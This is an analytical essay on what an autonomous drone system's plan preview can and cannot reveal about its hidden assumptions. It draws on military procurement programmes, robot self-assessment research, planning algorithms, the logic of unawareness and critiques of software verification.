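# What an autonomous system's list of assumptions leaves out, and how far to trust a clean plan preview

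## What a plan preview shows and how an assumption can be missing from it

A plan preview shows an operator how an autonomous system has interpreted an order, what actions it plans to take and, in some designs, what assumptions the plan rests on. The operator can then approve, change or cancel the plan before the system acts. Previews matter most when one person supervises several uncrewed vehicles (drones, robot boats, ground robots) by giving them goals rather than steering them by hand, because that person has few other chances to notice a misunderstanding before the vehicles set off.

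A plan preview resembles the military backbrief, an older procedure in which a subordinate repeats an order to the commander and explains how he or she intends to carry it out before anyone acts. The commander listens for differences in how the two of them understood the order. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the software, because a lieutenant and a commander share most of their background. Both know what a village is, what day it is and why anybody would want a road searched. A lieutenant who leaves something out of a backbrief usually thought it too obvious to mention, but software may leave something out because nothing in the software represents it.

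*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) uses a three-level model of what such a display should contain. The paper starts from the US military doctrine that human operators must supervise these systems and answer for the results, which requires them to understand the risks and limitations. The basic display covers the software agent's goals, plans and progress. A fuller one adds its reasoning and the constraints of the environment, and the fullest adds projected outcomes, possible limitations and uncertainty. But even the fullest display can only draw on what the software represents in some form, and a plan can depend on things it doesn't represent.

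### Programmes that turn orders into drone tasking

Most military drones still need at least one trained operator each, and the Pentagon wants to replace this with spoken or typed orders to a whole group. On 13 January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), an office that brings in commercial technology, opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". DIU (2026) describes this as a layer of technology that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine execution. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance for companies. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". Another tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". An echelon is defined by geometry, but deciding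 what counts as a threat takes judgement, so the software needs some category of its own to stand in for the word.

There is less on confirming how the system has interpreted an order. DIU's announcement quotes a general who wants the human always to keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why", but it doesn't require the software to show its interpretation and wait for approval. The guidance does require realistic displays of communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control". That phrase refers to an operator's mistaken belief, for instance that the vehicles can still receive orders. Under the same guidance, the link is expected to be intermittent, and Breaking Defense describes software that adapts its plan without asking for new instructions. In those conditions, the operator's last good chance to correct anything may be just before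 departure.

An older requirement comes closer to a machine backbrief. US Special Operations Command's *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Voice Control at the Edge* (2022), which covers voice control for small drones, includes a "Command Verification" item that requires the system to confirm receipt, relay input it misunderstood and suggest missing or incorrect input. This would catch an order that the software fails to parse. It would help much less if the software parsed the order without trouble but got the meaning wrong, because it would then have no misunderstanding to relay. The document also requires the system to begin acting within three seconds of a spoken command, with a goal of a tenth of a second, which is too short for anyone to read a preview.

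Scout AI (2026) says it has run a mixed group of air and ground vehicles with Fury, software that builds a mission plan from plain-language intent and submits it to the commander for approval before executing it. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarm control* adds that Fury writes instructions in each vehicle's native format, leaves the vehicle's own flight controller and autonomy software unmodified, and adjusts the plan as the situation changes. Because the commander approves the plan before the mission starts, an assumption introduced by a later adjustment would need a new preview.

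Confining language models to translation doesn't do much to contain the risk, because the gaps in an order have to be filled during translation. Language models "tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions", Strachan writes in *Team Players*, a survey of natural-language control for uncrewed vessels, and he warns that small differences in phrasing could change what an order means. Some of the people involved still hope that this limit will contain the risk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), two unnamed people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm or choosing targets. Several defence officials want the same limit for generative AI in general, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join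 Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, and it may be sensible for other reasons.

There are no public results yet on how well the competing systems handle any of this. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress and promised to release the results when the challenge ends (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). Evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload (ExecutiveGov, *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*). That criterion discourages long lists of assumptions, because they take time to read.

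### Defining an assumption by behaviour

Here, assuming something doesn't require having a thought about it, as it does in everyday speech. Suppose a commuter walks to the bus stop at her usual time on a public holiday, without considering which timetable is running. She is assuming it's the weekday one, because she acts as if it is and would have had to leave at a different time if it weren't.

The same two conditions apply to machines. A system assumes *p* when it acts as if *p* is true and, if *p* were false, would have to act differently to do what the order-giver wanted. The second condition excludes irrelevant facts. For example, a plan for a daylight search assumes nothing about the phase of the moon, because the plan would not need to change if the phase were different. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) uses a similar definition for code that language models write.

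Neither condition depends on what is stored inside the system, so an observer can find an assumption from outside by making *p* false in a simulation and changing nothing else. If the drones fly the same plan and the result is now wrong, the plan assumed *p*. This definition is broad, perhaps too broad. It counts the assumption that gravity will continue, which every flight plan makes and no operator needs to see on a screen. The assumptions worth worrying about are those that could realistically be false on the day of the flight.

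Listed assumptions are those the system both represents and shows. For example, the software stores a maximum wind speed, compares it with the forecast and prints a line on the display.

Other assumptions exist as data in the system but never reach the operator. Suppose the camera software on one drone discards any object below a certain size as noise. The threshold is a number in that drone's memory, and a search for vehicles depends on that number being small enough. An orchestrator that doesn't modify each drone's own software might have no access to the number. Mixed fleets make this more likely, and the Pentagon is asking for them. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that swarms at the Pentagon's "Crucible" event must have at least four drones operating at once, with control and autonomy software from several vendors. Ordinary engineering can fix a missing assumption of this kind, since somebody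 only has to find the number, pass it to the display and decide whether the operator has time to look at it.

When an assumption is unrepresented, the system has no number, variable or sentence for it, so a better screen can't show it. A rough way to tell whether the assumption that *p* is unrepresented or merely not displayed is to ask an engineer with full access to the software to point to the data that concerns *p*. If the engineer can find it, the preview just isn't showing it; otherwise, the system is acting on something it has no way to report.

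### Six drones and a road

Suppose an operator tells six drones, "search the road north of the river for vehicles, stay away from the village". The software divides the road into six stretches, one per drone, and draws a boundary around the village that no drone may cross. The preview shows the routes and the boundary, and lists four assumptions: the batteries hold enough charge, the wind is within limits, satellite navigation is working and the map is recent enough. All four hold. The preview is clean, meaning it shows no violated assumption, warning or doubt, and the operator approves it.

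The operator wanted to know whether vehicles were using the road that morning. Each drone flies its stretch once and reports what its camera picked up, so it misses a lorry that pulls out of a barn ten minutes later. The plan relied on the assumption that one pass over the road counts as a search, though the drones may have been able to fly it three times. Nobody recorded that assumption. A programmer once wrote a routine that follows a line from end to end and stops, and named it "search". The software has since made a single pass whenever an order doesn't specify the number. This is an implicit default, a choice the software makes when an order leaves something unspecified, without recording it as a choice.

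Orders often leave details unspecified. "Move right", for example, doesn't specify whose right. The slides for *Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) present a design in which the drone first turns to face the operator and then takes directions from the operator's point of view, so "move right" sends it to its own left. The designers noticed this choice and wrote it down, but a team that coded "right" as the drone's right without thinking about it would also have made a choice.

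The word "village" causes a different problem. The software treats a village as a cluster of buildings on the map, while the operator meant the places where people live. Families are living in a camp of tents beside the road, a little way beyond the last house, so the drones respect the boundary but fly low over the tents. The order did mention villages, and the software has a category for them, but that category covers different things from the operator's. A system's set of categories is usually called its ontology, so this is an ontology mismatch. If anything, the preview makes the mismatch harder to spot. It shows a boundary labeled "village", the operator reads the label in the ordinary sense, and the two appear to agree. A human subordinate who gave a backbrief by reciting the order word for word would leave the same gap.

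It is also market day. Carts and vans fill the road, and half the village is out among them. The drones count forty vehicles accurately, but the count is no use to the operator, and keeping away from the houses does not keep the drones away from the villagers. Market day is unmodelled context, meaning a fact about the situation that matters to the order but has no place in the system's model. The software has no calendar of local events and nothing that depends on one, whereas for the village it had a category that was too narrow.

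These sources overlap. An engineer could fix any of the three gaps, but the hard part is thinking of the gap beforehand. A setting for the number of passes would let the preview list the implicit default. A category for temporary settlements would cover the tents, and a field for local events would cover the market.

An attentive operator might also catch two of the three unlisted assumptions from the preview. The routes show a single line along each stretch of road, and anyone who knows about the tents can see that the boundary leaves out their field. Nothing on the screen points to the market. So a preview can help expose an assumption it doesn't list, but the operator has to supply the missing knowledge and study the map despite the four reassuring lines of text below it.

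### Four views and the questions between them

One view is that the system should list as many of its assumptions as it can and run an assumption checker on each, which is code that tests during the operation whether the assumption still holds. A more pessimistic view is that no system can complete such a list, because it cannot report what it has no means of expressing, and that operators should treat every list as unfinished. Others would have people outside the system, such as testers or somebody who knows the district, look for the assumptions that its software misses. Some would rely mainly on safeguards that work without the list, namely fixed limits on what the vehicles may do and progress checkers, which test whether the task is advancing as expected and so can detect trouble whatever its cause.

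A programme could adopt all four at once. They differ on what to work on next and how much an operator should relax, and those differences depend on the answers to three questions.

A programmed planner can list only the assumptions its programmers provided for. A language model, if asked, might well answer that it had assumed one pass would be enough, or ask whether anything is happening in the village today. If language models do this reliably, the case for letting systems list their own assumptions is much stronger.

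The value of looking for unlisted assumptions depends on how often they cause serious failures. If most serious failures come instead from listed assumptions that broke, or from warnings that people ignored, then effort is best spent checking the existing list more carefully, and the examples of the tents and the market are a distraction.

The operator in the example had four true statements and a plan that was wrong in three ways. But the example was constructed to have that result, so we can't use it to estimate how often a plan with a clean preview is bad, or how much trust a clean preview deserves.

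## The case for having the system list and check its own assumptions

An operator who knows four of the things a plan depends on can judge it better than one who knows none. The preview for the six drones listed the assumption that the map was recent enough, and an operator who had heard about a new track north of the river could have corrected it immediately. On this view, the market's absence from the list is a reason to make the list longer.

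Supporters also value the list because they can test it. Engineers can break a listed assumption on purpose, for instance by loading an old map, and count how often the checker detects the problem. They can't run such a test on a general warning that the plan may depend on things its designers never thought of. That warning applies to every plan, so it doesn't help an operator decide whether to approve a particular one.

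A designer cannot avoid the problem by building a system that assumes nothing. In *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, Gautam, Whiting and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method beats every other when averaged over all possible problems. An algorithm does well on some problems because its built-in assumptions suit them. When those assumptions fail, the robot's behaviour becomes harder to predict and is less likely to be satisfactory.

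### Where assumptions fit in the transparency model

Cha and colleagues' three-level display model comes from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report. The report adapts a theory that people keep track of a changing situation by perceiving its elements, understanding what these mean together, and projecting what will happen next. It applies the same three steps to a software agent.

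For the six drones, level 1 would show the routes and the boundary around the village. Level 2 would explain, for example, why the drone with the fullest battery has the longest stretch of road, and level 3 would give the likelihood of success.

Assumptions don't have a level of their own. They come under "directability", one of four features that earlier researchers had asked of transparent automation. Directability means letting operators modify assumptions and guide the problem solving. Some assumptions would also appear at level 2 as constraints, or at level 3 as limitations. In one of the report's examples, a weather report is so old that it may no longer be accurate, which could make some of the plan options outdated. But a designer could fill in all three levels without listing the assumptions. The report also allows an operator who is short of time to skip level 2, where many of the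 assumptions would be, and decide based only on the proposed action and the projected outcome.

Directability is more ambitious than display, because an operator who can change "one pass" to "three passes" gets a better plan as well as a warning about the old one. But the software needs a setting for the number of passes, and in the example it had none.

Chen and colleagues also describe an interface that can show a gap in the software's information. The interface is for a planned robot that accompanies soldiers on foot, and it places icons on a map of possible routes. A blue icon with a cell tower means that the robot needs more information about signal strength. Showing this gap is better than leaving it hidden, and it is possible because someone gave the software a field for signal strength, so it can detect when the field is empty.

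Supporters of this approach aren't necessarily trying to reassure anyone. The report states that transparency need not increase trust, since an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. It also notes that each addition to the display gives the operator more to take in.

### Assumption-alignment tracking

An operator can't tell from a line such as "wind within limits" how much it would matter if the wind were too strong. Gautam and colleagues tried to solve this problem in 2022 with assumption-alignment tracking, a method that uses a list of assumptions to forecast how well the robot will do.

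The designers first list what the robot's decision-making algorithms assume. Some assumptions concern an algorithm's inputs, including the sensors, the motors and the surroundings. Others concern its outputs, for example that the mapping software will keep putting a stationary wall in the same place. The designers then write an assumption checker for each one. Many of the input checkers can run before the robot moves, so a preview can include their results. Most of the output checkers can run only once the robot is moving.

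Call the written assumptions φ₁ to φ_M. At time *t* the checkers return a row of results, **x**(*t*), with one entry for each assumption. The rows collected so far form what the paper calls the alignment profile:

X(*t*) = ⟨**x**(1), **x**(2), …, **x**(*t*)⟩

The robot also has an estimate of how well it will do if everything is normal. The paper calls this the purported performance and writes it p̂(*t*). The forecast combines the two:

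p(*t*) = f(p̂(*t*), X(*t*))

The function f determines how far to adjust the normal estimate, given what the checkers have found. The paper doesn't prescribe a particular f, and a designer can have the robot learn one from its past runs.

When the profile contains few or no violations, the robot forecasts normal performance, so p(*t*) is roughly p̂(*t*). This formula describes a clean preview. If an assumption ψ is missing from the list φ₁ to φ_M, two mornings that differ only in whether ψ is true have the same X(*t*), and therefore the same forecast, unless the difference affects something a checker measures. Market day is an example, because the batteries, wind, satellite navigation and map give the same readings whether or not the villagers are out on the road.

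A supporter can reply that the disturbance often does reach a checker. In the researchers' robots, violations tended to occur together. Too much camera noise, for example, often caused the software to flag abnormal motor behavior as well. Checking a short list can therefore reveal some problems that start outside it. I find this the most persuasive argument for a partial list, but it only works if the false assumption affects how the vehicle senses or moves, and a drone flying low over a camp of tents still senses and moves normally.

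### Four mazes and a charger

Gautam and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot that had to reach its charger within a time limit, using an overhead camera. One algorithm made a map from the camera image, another planned a path, and a third drove the wheels. The mapping algorithm assumed, among other things, that the robot was blue, the charger was red and nothing else in view had those colours. The planning algorithm assumed that nothing but the robot moved. The driving algorithm assumed that the wheels ran straight and at the expected speed. In all, the team wrote more than twenty checkers, each returning true or false at every time step.

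The normal estimate of the total time was the time already spent plus the time the rest of the path should take:

p̂(*t*) = *t* + 4|P| + 1.2 · dist(P) / v_max

Here |P| is the number of straight segments left in the path, dist(P) is their total length and v_max is the robot's assumed top speed. The robot needs about four seconds to turn at each segment, and the factor of 1.2 allows for small corrections along the way. For a 100-metre path with five segments and an assumed top speed of 10 metres per second, the estimate at the start is 20 + 12 = 32 seconds.

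The researchers then interfered with the robot by combining a camera setting (noise or distortion) with a wheel setting (speed or a drift to one side) in each run. They ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes. The robot tended to take longer in runs where the checkers detected more violations per unit of time. The correlations were 0.778, 0.874, 0.802 and 0.890 in the four mazes, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The simulator stopped every run at 400 seconds, so the slowest runs might have taken much longer than their recorded times.

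The team turned violations into a forecast with a nearest-neighbour predictor (*k* = 15). It finds the 15 moments in past runs most similar to the present one, based on the checker results and, in the fullest version, the robot's speed and progress. Each match supplies a multiplier, so if that run took twice as long as its normal estimate, the 32 seconds above becomes 64. The probability of success is the share of the 15 predictions that fall within the time limit, with closer matches given more weight.

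The team trained the predictor on two mazes and tested it on the other two. Early in a run, the checkers separated successes from failures better than speed and progress did. Combining the checkers with speed and progress worked best overall. The early advantage matters for previews because a vehicle that hasn't left has no progress to measure.

These are good results for a list that covers the right things. The test mazes had new layouts but the same kinds of fault as in training (noise, distortion, speed and drift), and each kind already had its own checker. We therefore can't tell from the correlations how well the method handles a problem whose cause nobody listed.

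Another part of the study seems closer to that question. The researchers repeated the forecasts with only some of the checkers. The sensor checkers alone did well for relatively little programming effort, even though half of the settings the researchers had varied were in the wheels. But every run paired a wheel setting with a camera setting, so the sensor checkers usually had some camera fault to detect. A harder test would break only the assumption whose checker had been removed. When the checkers missed a failure in later trials, the causes included a faulty checker and a condition absent from the training data.

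### The camera nobody checked, and the cost of the rest

The navigation robot's mapping software depended on the camera being in the expected place and pointing straight down. The designers wrote this assumption down, but a checker for it was too difficult to build, so the assumption was missing from the robot's own list. If somebody had knocked the camera sideways, no checker would have tested for that directly, though some might have detected the effects.

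How hard an assumption is to check is a poor guide to its importance, so a list of only what the software can check may leave out something serious. An easy remedy is to print the unchecked assumption anyway and mark it "not checked". The operator could then send someone to look at the camera. The preview would no longer be clean, which is probably appropriate when an assumption hasn't been checked.

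Checking the rest took a lot of work. The code that produced the robot's behaviour came to about 1,100 lines, while the tracking took over 2,700. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, a fuller account from 2023, Cao, Gautam and colleagues concede that lines of code are an imperfect measure, but report that the tracking took them more effort than the behaviour. They also suspect that some of the effort would be offset by work it saved, as often happens when programmers write tests alongside their code. For example, a programmer who had to write down the assumptions behind the "search" routine might have noticed that it flies each road only once.

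The fuller account adds a simulated robot in a grid maze and a real robot arm that arranges coloured blocks on a table. The arm's designers again left out a checker for the camera's calibration, because a bad calibration is hard to detect in real time. They also left out a checker for the planner's output. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that identifying every assumption can be "difficult or even infeasible", and they add progress checkers partly to make up for this.

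Another limitation is that the method requires designers to understand the whole system in depth, which is hard when they assemble it from software that other people wrote, as they would for the Pentagon's multi-vendor swarms. Cao and colleagues suggest that the makers of common robotics software could label it with its assumptions or include checkers. If vendors did that, the orchestrator could at least obtain the object-size threshold buried in one drone's camera software.

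The method also assumes a single robot. For teams, the paper proposes either combining each robot's assessment or writing checkers for the team as a whole. Six drones would probably need both, since each could fly its stretch of road correctly while the team still missed part of the road.

### Planners that generate assumptions themselves

Much of that effort comes from having people write the list, but some planners can produce their own. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Pellier and Fiorino, 2004) starts from the standard kind of planner, in which each action has preconditions, facts that must hold before the action can go ahead. For example, a taxi can move from downtown to the park only if it is downtown and has at least ten units of fuel. If a standard planner can't establish that there is enough fuel, it can't use the action.

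Their planner carries on and records the missing fact as an assumption. The result is a plan in which each action α comes with a set H_α of things that would have to be true:

χ = (⟨H_α₁, α₁⟩, …, ⟨H_αₙ, αₙ⟩)

If H_α is empty, the action needs no assumptions. Otherwise the set may contain facts the planner has no information about, facts it has recorded as false, and numerical limits that the situation doesn't meet. An operator would want to know which kind each assumption is, because somebody needs to check the tank if the planner has no information on the fuel, but fill it if there isn't enough. In the paper, the assumptions become new goals for other software agents, which may be able to make them true.

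This is closer to a system that discovers its own assumptions, but it can only find preconditions that somebody already wrote into its actions. The algorithm takes an action's preconditions one at a time, skips those already in its knowledge base and adds the others to H_α, with the particular taxi or place filled in. A drone planner of this kind could list "enough battery for the third stretch" without being told to, but it couldn't list "no market today" unless an action already had a precondition about markets.

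The paper's example dialogue shows that a system also needs an agent with different knowledge to point out conditions it has left out. The first agent plans to drive a passenger called Fred to the park and states that it lacks fuel. A second agent offers the fuel, then objects that somebody has to pay for the taxi, a condition the first agent had not stated. The second agent could object only because the first had set out its plan, which is a point in favour of previews even when their lists are short.

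### Machine self-confidence

Other researchers have tried to summarise all of this as a degree of machine self-confidence, meaning a robot's assessment of its own ability to carry out an assigned task. According to the review by Cao and colleagues, one approach scores five factors separately: how well the system interpreted the command, whether its model of the world is valid, how good its planning algorithm is, what outcomes it expects, and how it has performed before.

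The command interpretation factor would cover the village and the tents, and model validity would cover the market. The methods the review describes are for the planning algorithm and the expected outcomes, which are easier to score because the software can compare plans inside its own model. To score its interpretation of "village", it would need independent evidence of what the operator meant.

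Assumption-alignment tracking has a similar limit. Its forecasts compare the robot's expected performance with a standard that the designers supply, such as reaching the charger within 300 seconds. If the software defines "search" as one pass, the standard probably requires only one pass too, so the forecast can be accurate even when the user meant something else.

Even for the right task, the forecasts need correction before they are displayed. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, measured the average gap between the forecast probability of success and how often the robot actually succeeded. It was 9.2 percentage points in the navigation task and 24.4 for the real arm. With a gap of 24.4 points, a forecast of 90% could mean the arm succeeds only about two times in three.

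They then trained a second model to estimate whether each forecast of success or failure was right, and its estimates were off by only 0.7 points in navigation and 2.6 for the arm. The model uses four inputs: how closely the current checker results resemble past ones, how decisive the original forecast was, how much of the expected total time has passed, and how much of the task is complete. Before departure, the last two are zero for every plan. In the navigation task, versions with only two of the inputs had errors of between 3.7 and 11.2 points, depending on the pair, so a preview would probably benefit less than the full model's results suggest.

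Another weakness of the resemblance measure is that it compares checker results, so it can't distinguish a morning on which only an unlisted assumption is false from the ordinary mornings on which the robot succeeded. The evidence available to the second model would then support endorsing the forecast.

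## The case that no system can complete the list from the inside

So far, every improvement to a list of assumptions has started with a person. Designers wrote the navigation robot's checkers, and someone had to list fuel as a precondition for the taxi before the planner could report a shortage. On the pessimistic view, this dependence won't go away, because a system can't work out from its own data what the data leaves out. The arguments for this view come from early logic-based AI, the formal study of knowledge and a critique of software verification. They don't all prove the same thing, and some prove less than the pessimistic view claims.

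### The qualification problem

In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, considers a program that acts on written rules, one of which must state when a rowing boat will get somebody across a river. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. A programmer can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and a reader will still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

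He illustrates it with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A listener proposes walking to a bridge upstream, since nobody said there wasn't one. When the puzzle-setter rules out bridges, the listener suggests a helicopter. Shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. Adding a sentence to the puzzle would answer each objection, but the listener could always raise another.

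An operator needs to hear only about conditions that could realistically fail, not about sea monsters. But somebody still has to judge which conditions those are, and that depends on the place and the day. A crowd of carts is unlikely on most country roads but close to certain on this one on market day.

Assigning probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty either. McCarthy points out that people settle on the ordinary reading of a situation before they consider bridges or sea monsters, so they usually wouldn't assign a probability to either. Similarly, a drone planner can put the chance of high wind at 2% only because wind is one of its variables.

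The qualification problem shows that nobody can write down every condition for an action to succeed. But this applies to people too, and they still row across rivers without a complete list. The problem also doesn't put any particular condition beyond a system's reach, since a programmer who thinks of leaks can add the condition that the boat doesn't leak.

### Assumptions built into the rules of inference

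A program that waited for a complete set of conditions would never act, so programmers let programs draw conclusions from incomplete information. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats anything it can't establish from its records as false. If a timetable shows no train to the coast on Sunday, the program concludes that there isn't one. A default rule is more selective, letting the program draw a particular conclusion as long as nothing known contradicts it. McCarthy cites Raymond Reiter's 1980 account of default reasoning as related to his own method.

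Suppose an engineer gives the six drones' software a field for local events and a rule that tells the planner to expect ordinary traffic if today's records show no event. Nobody fills in the field. On market day the software finds no event in its records and plans for ordinary traffic. The rule's handling of an empty result assumes that the record of events is complete, though no sentence in the software states this. A different rule could treat the same empty field as missing information, as the interface for the soldiers' robot does with signal strength.

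Such assumptions are hard to find by looking through the planner's reasoning. Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means adding facts never removes a conclusion. Default reasoning isn't, because adding "there is a market today" would remove the conclusion about ordinary traffic. That conclusion therefore depended on a fact being absent, as well as on the facts that were present. A preview could print every sentence the planner used and still omit that dependence. An engineer who knows about the rule can add a line such as "no events recorded, so assuming none", and probably should. In the original example, though, the software had neither the field nor the rule.

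Planning software has carried much larger assumptions in the same way. *Planning for Contingencies* (Pryor and Collins, 1996) identifies three "perfect knowledge" assumptions in what it calls classical planners. The planner knows the starting conditions fully, every action has a predictable outcome, and nothing in the world changes except through the planner's own actions. One example of the last is that nobody else will use the car and empty its tank. A classical planner doesn't need to state this, because it represents change only as an effect of its own actions and so has no way to represent another driver. The six drones' software treated the road in much the same way when it counted a stretch as searched after one pass, although a lorry could still pull out of a barn.

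Pryor and Collins built a planner called Cassandra that relaxes the first two assumptions. If a drinks machine sometimes fails for reasons the planner can neither perceive nor influence, the designer gives the outcome a precondition labelled "unknown". Cassandra then plans a branch for each outcome and adds steps to find out which branch applies. An operator who previewed such a plan would learn much more about what could go wrong.

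But the designer has to supply every source of uncertainty and every possible outcome of each. Pryor and Collins acknowledge that Cassandra assumes all of these are known, and that it doesn't handle events caused by anyone else. It also treats the sources as independent, which would be wrong if the same fog blinded two drones' cameras. The "unknown" label marks a gap the designer has already noticed, so it couldn't have stood for a market that nobody had considered.

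The older planners' reliance on perfect knowledge can be worthwhile, as Pryor and Collins note, when little is uncertain or when failures are easy to recover from. A drone can fly a road again if it misses a lorry, but it can't undo a low pass over a crowd.

### What an agent can know about its own unawareness

Logicians distinguish being unsure whether something is true from unawareness, which is lacking the concept needed to consider it. The standard logic of knowledge cannot represent unawareness because it defines an agent's knowledge as whatever is true in every state of affairs the agent considers possible. The agent therefore knows every tautology, so software with no concept of a market would "know" that today either is or isn't market day.

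To avoid this, Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, a paper whose first version appeared in 2006, use three operators, which come from earlier work by Fagin and Halpern:

- K*φ*, implicit knowledge: *φ* is true in every state the agent considers possible.
- A*φ*, awareness: *φ* is one of the sentences the agent is aware of.
- X*φ*, explicit knowledge: the agent implicitly knows *φ* and is aware of it.

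In symbols, the last definition is X*φ* ⇔ K*φ* ∧ A*φ*. An "agent" here can be a person or a program. Explicit knowledge is the kind that matters for a preview, because a system can report only what it can express.

An agent can't explicitly know that it is unaware of a specific fact. The proof needs two premises. The first is that whatever is known is true (K*φ* implies *φ*). The second is that awareness of a sentence requires awareness of its parts. If *q* is the sentence "today is market day", then an agent that is aware of "I am unaware of *q*" is also aware of *q*.

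1. Suppose the agent explicitly knows that it is unaware of *q*, so X¬A*q*.
2. By the definition of X, both K¬A*q* and A¬A*q* hold.
3. From A¬A*q* and the premise about parts, the agent is aware of *q*, so A*q*.
4. From K¬A*q* and the premise about truth, the agent is unaware of *q*, so ¬A*q*.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The argument works for any *q*. To come up with the warning "I have no concept of market day", the drones' software would need the concept, which would make the warning false. A programmer could still make every preview display the fixed text "this software does not consider market days". That text would be true and quite possibly useful, but only the programmer would be aware of markets, since the software just displays the words. So the result limits only what a system can list from the inside, and somebody else may still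 be able to add to its list.

Halpern and Rêgo also show what an agent can know about the gap. Their logic allows statements about sentences in general, including

X(∃*x* ¬A*x*)

which means that the agent explicitly knows there is some sentence it is unaware of. This can be true although the agent can't name the sentence. The position of ∃ matters. If it came first, as in ∃*x* X(¬A*x*), there would have to be one particular sentence that the agent knows it is unaware of, and the proof rules that out.

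For the drones, the permitted statement would be something like "there may be relevant facts about this district that the software cannot represent". Supporters of lists find this kind of general warning unhelpful because it applies to every flight.

An admission that something may be missing is more useful when it points to someone who might know what it is. Halpern and Rêgo describe a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist because the specialist knows of things that could help, even though the doctor doesn't know what they are. Drone software could have a similar rule that tells the operator to call someone who lives near the road before approving a flight there. The designers would have to supply the rule, but they wouldn't have to think of specific possibilities such as a market.

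In the first version of the logic, under the usual assumptions, an agent always knew whether it was aware of everything. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, fixed this by letting the available vocabulary differ from one possible world to another. An agent can then be unsure whether its vocabulary covers everything or whether there are further sentences that it can label but not understand. It seems more reasonable to attach this kind of doubt to a preview than certainty that something is missing.

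Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, concludes that a rational agent can never know whether she knows everything, which seems to contradict this work. In the model, Ω is the set of all possible states, and K*E* is the set of states in which the agent knows that event *E* has occurred. Knowledge is always true (K*E* ⊆ *E*), and knowing an event means knowing whatever follows from it (if *E* ⊆ *F*, then K*E* ⊆ K*F*). Rathke represents the agent's lack of knowledge as ¬KΩ, the states outside KΩ. The set K¬KΩ, where she knows of this lack, must lie inside ¬KΩ because knowledge is true, and inside KΩ because ¬KΩ ⊆ Ω. Those two sets don't overlap, so K¬KΩ is empty.

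The proof is valid, but the conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. Since every event *E* is part of Ω, K*E* always lies inside KΩ. An agent in a state outside KΩ therefore knows nothing, not even a tautology. So the theorem rules out knowing that one knows nothing, which is a much stranger condition than missing one concept, and it doesn't refute Halpern and Rêgo's result. Rathke's observation about learning is more helpful and doesn't depend on the theorem. An agent who learns of a new event discovers that her knowledge was incomplete, but not whether anything is still missing. An engineer who adds a field for markets after a bad flight is in the same position.

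### Checking a program against its model

Checking the software more rigorously may not reveal missing assumptions. The most rigorous check available is program verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification of what it should do. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that even this proof can't establish what people want to know.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, observed that designers first form a model of the problem, which keeps some features of the world and ignores the rest. They then write both the program and the specification in terms of that model. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree, so Smith would call it a proof of "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". It doesn't show whether the model fits the world, and he thought nobody had a theory of that fit.

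A specification can fail even in arithmetic. Smith imagines a program that must take a number C and find A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The proof that the program meets its specification is sound, but the programmer wanted factors other than 1 and the number itself and forgot to write that down. If the programmer then excludes 1, the program could still return −1 and −14.

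His main example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The officials who met to assess the threat doubted the warning because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and Khrushchev was in New York. A proof that the software met its specification would probably not have helped, since designers who hadn't thought of the moon would have left it out of the specification too. Khrushchev's whereabouts helped the officials interpret the warning, though a model of radar signals would not have included them.

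Smith argues that simulation has the same limit, because its builders also work from a model. The earlier test makes *p* false in a simulation, so running it for the market requires somebody to put a market in the simulator first. The test can show whether the plan depends on a condition somebody already suspects, but it can't identify which conditions to suspect.

Smith's argument applies less well to assumption checkers than to proofs. A checker that reads a wind sensor compares part of the model with the actual wind. Smith allows for this kind of feedback. His example is an industrial robot that uses cameras or force sensors to check whether a wheel is where its model puts it. Three of the four checks in the drones' preview, those on batteries, wind and satellite signals, could also use real measurements. A clean result can therefore be good evidence about the things measured, but it doesn't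 show that they were the right things to measure.

Smith also describes the background assumptions of a specification as "unstated and unstatable", which seems too strong if it means each of them separately. A buyer who orders a refrigerator by temperature, power, price and volume also expects it not to fling projectiles when the door opens, and Smith easily stated that assumption once he had thought of it. But as with the rowing boat, nobody can finish writing down the whole set.

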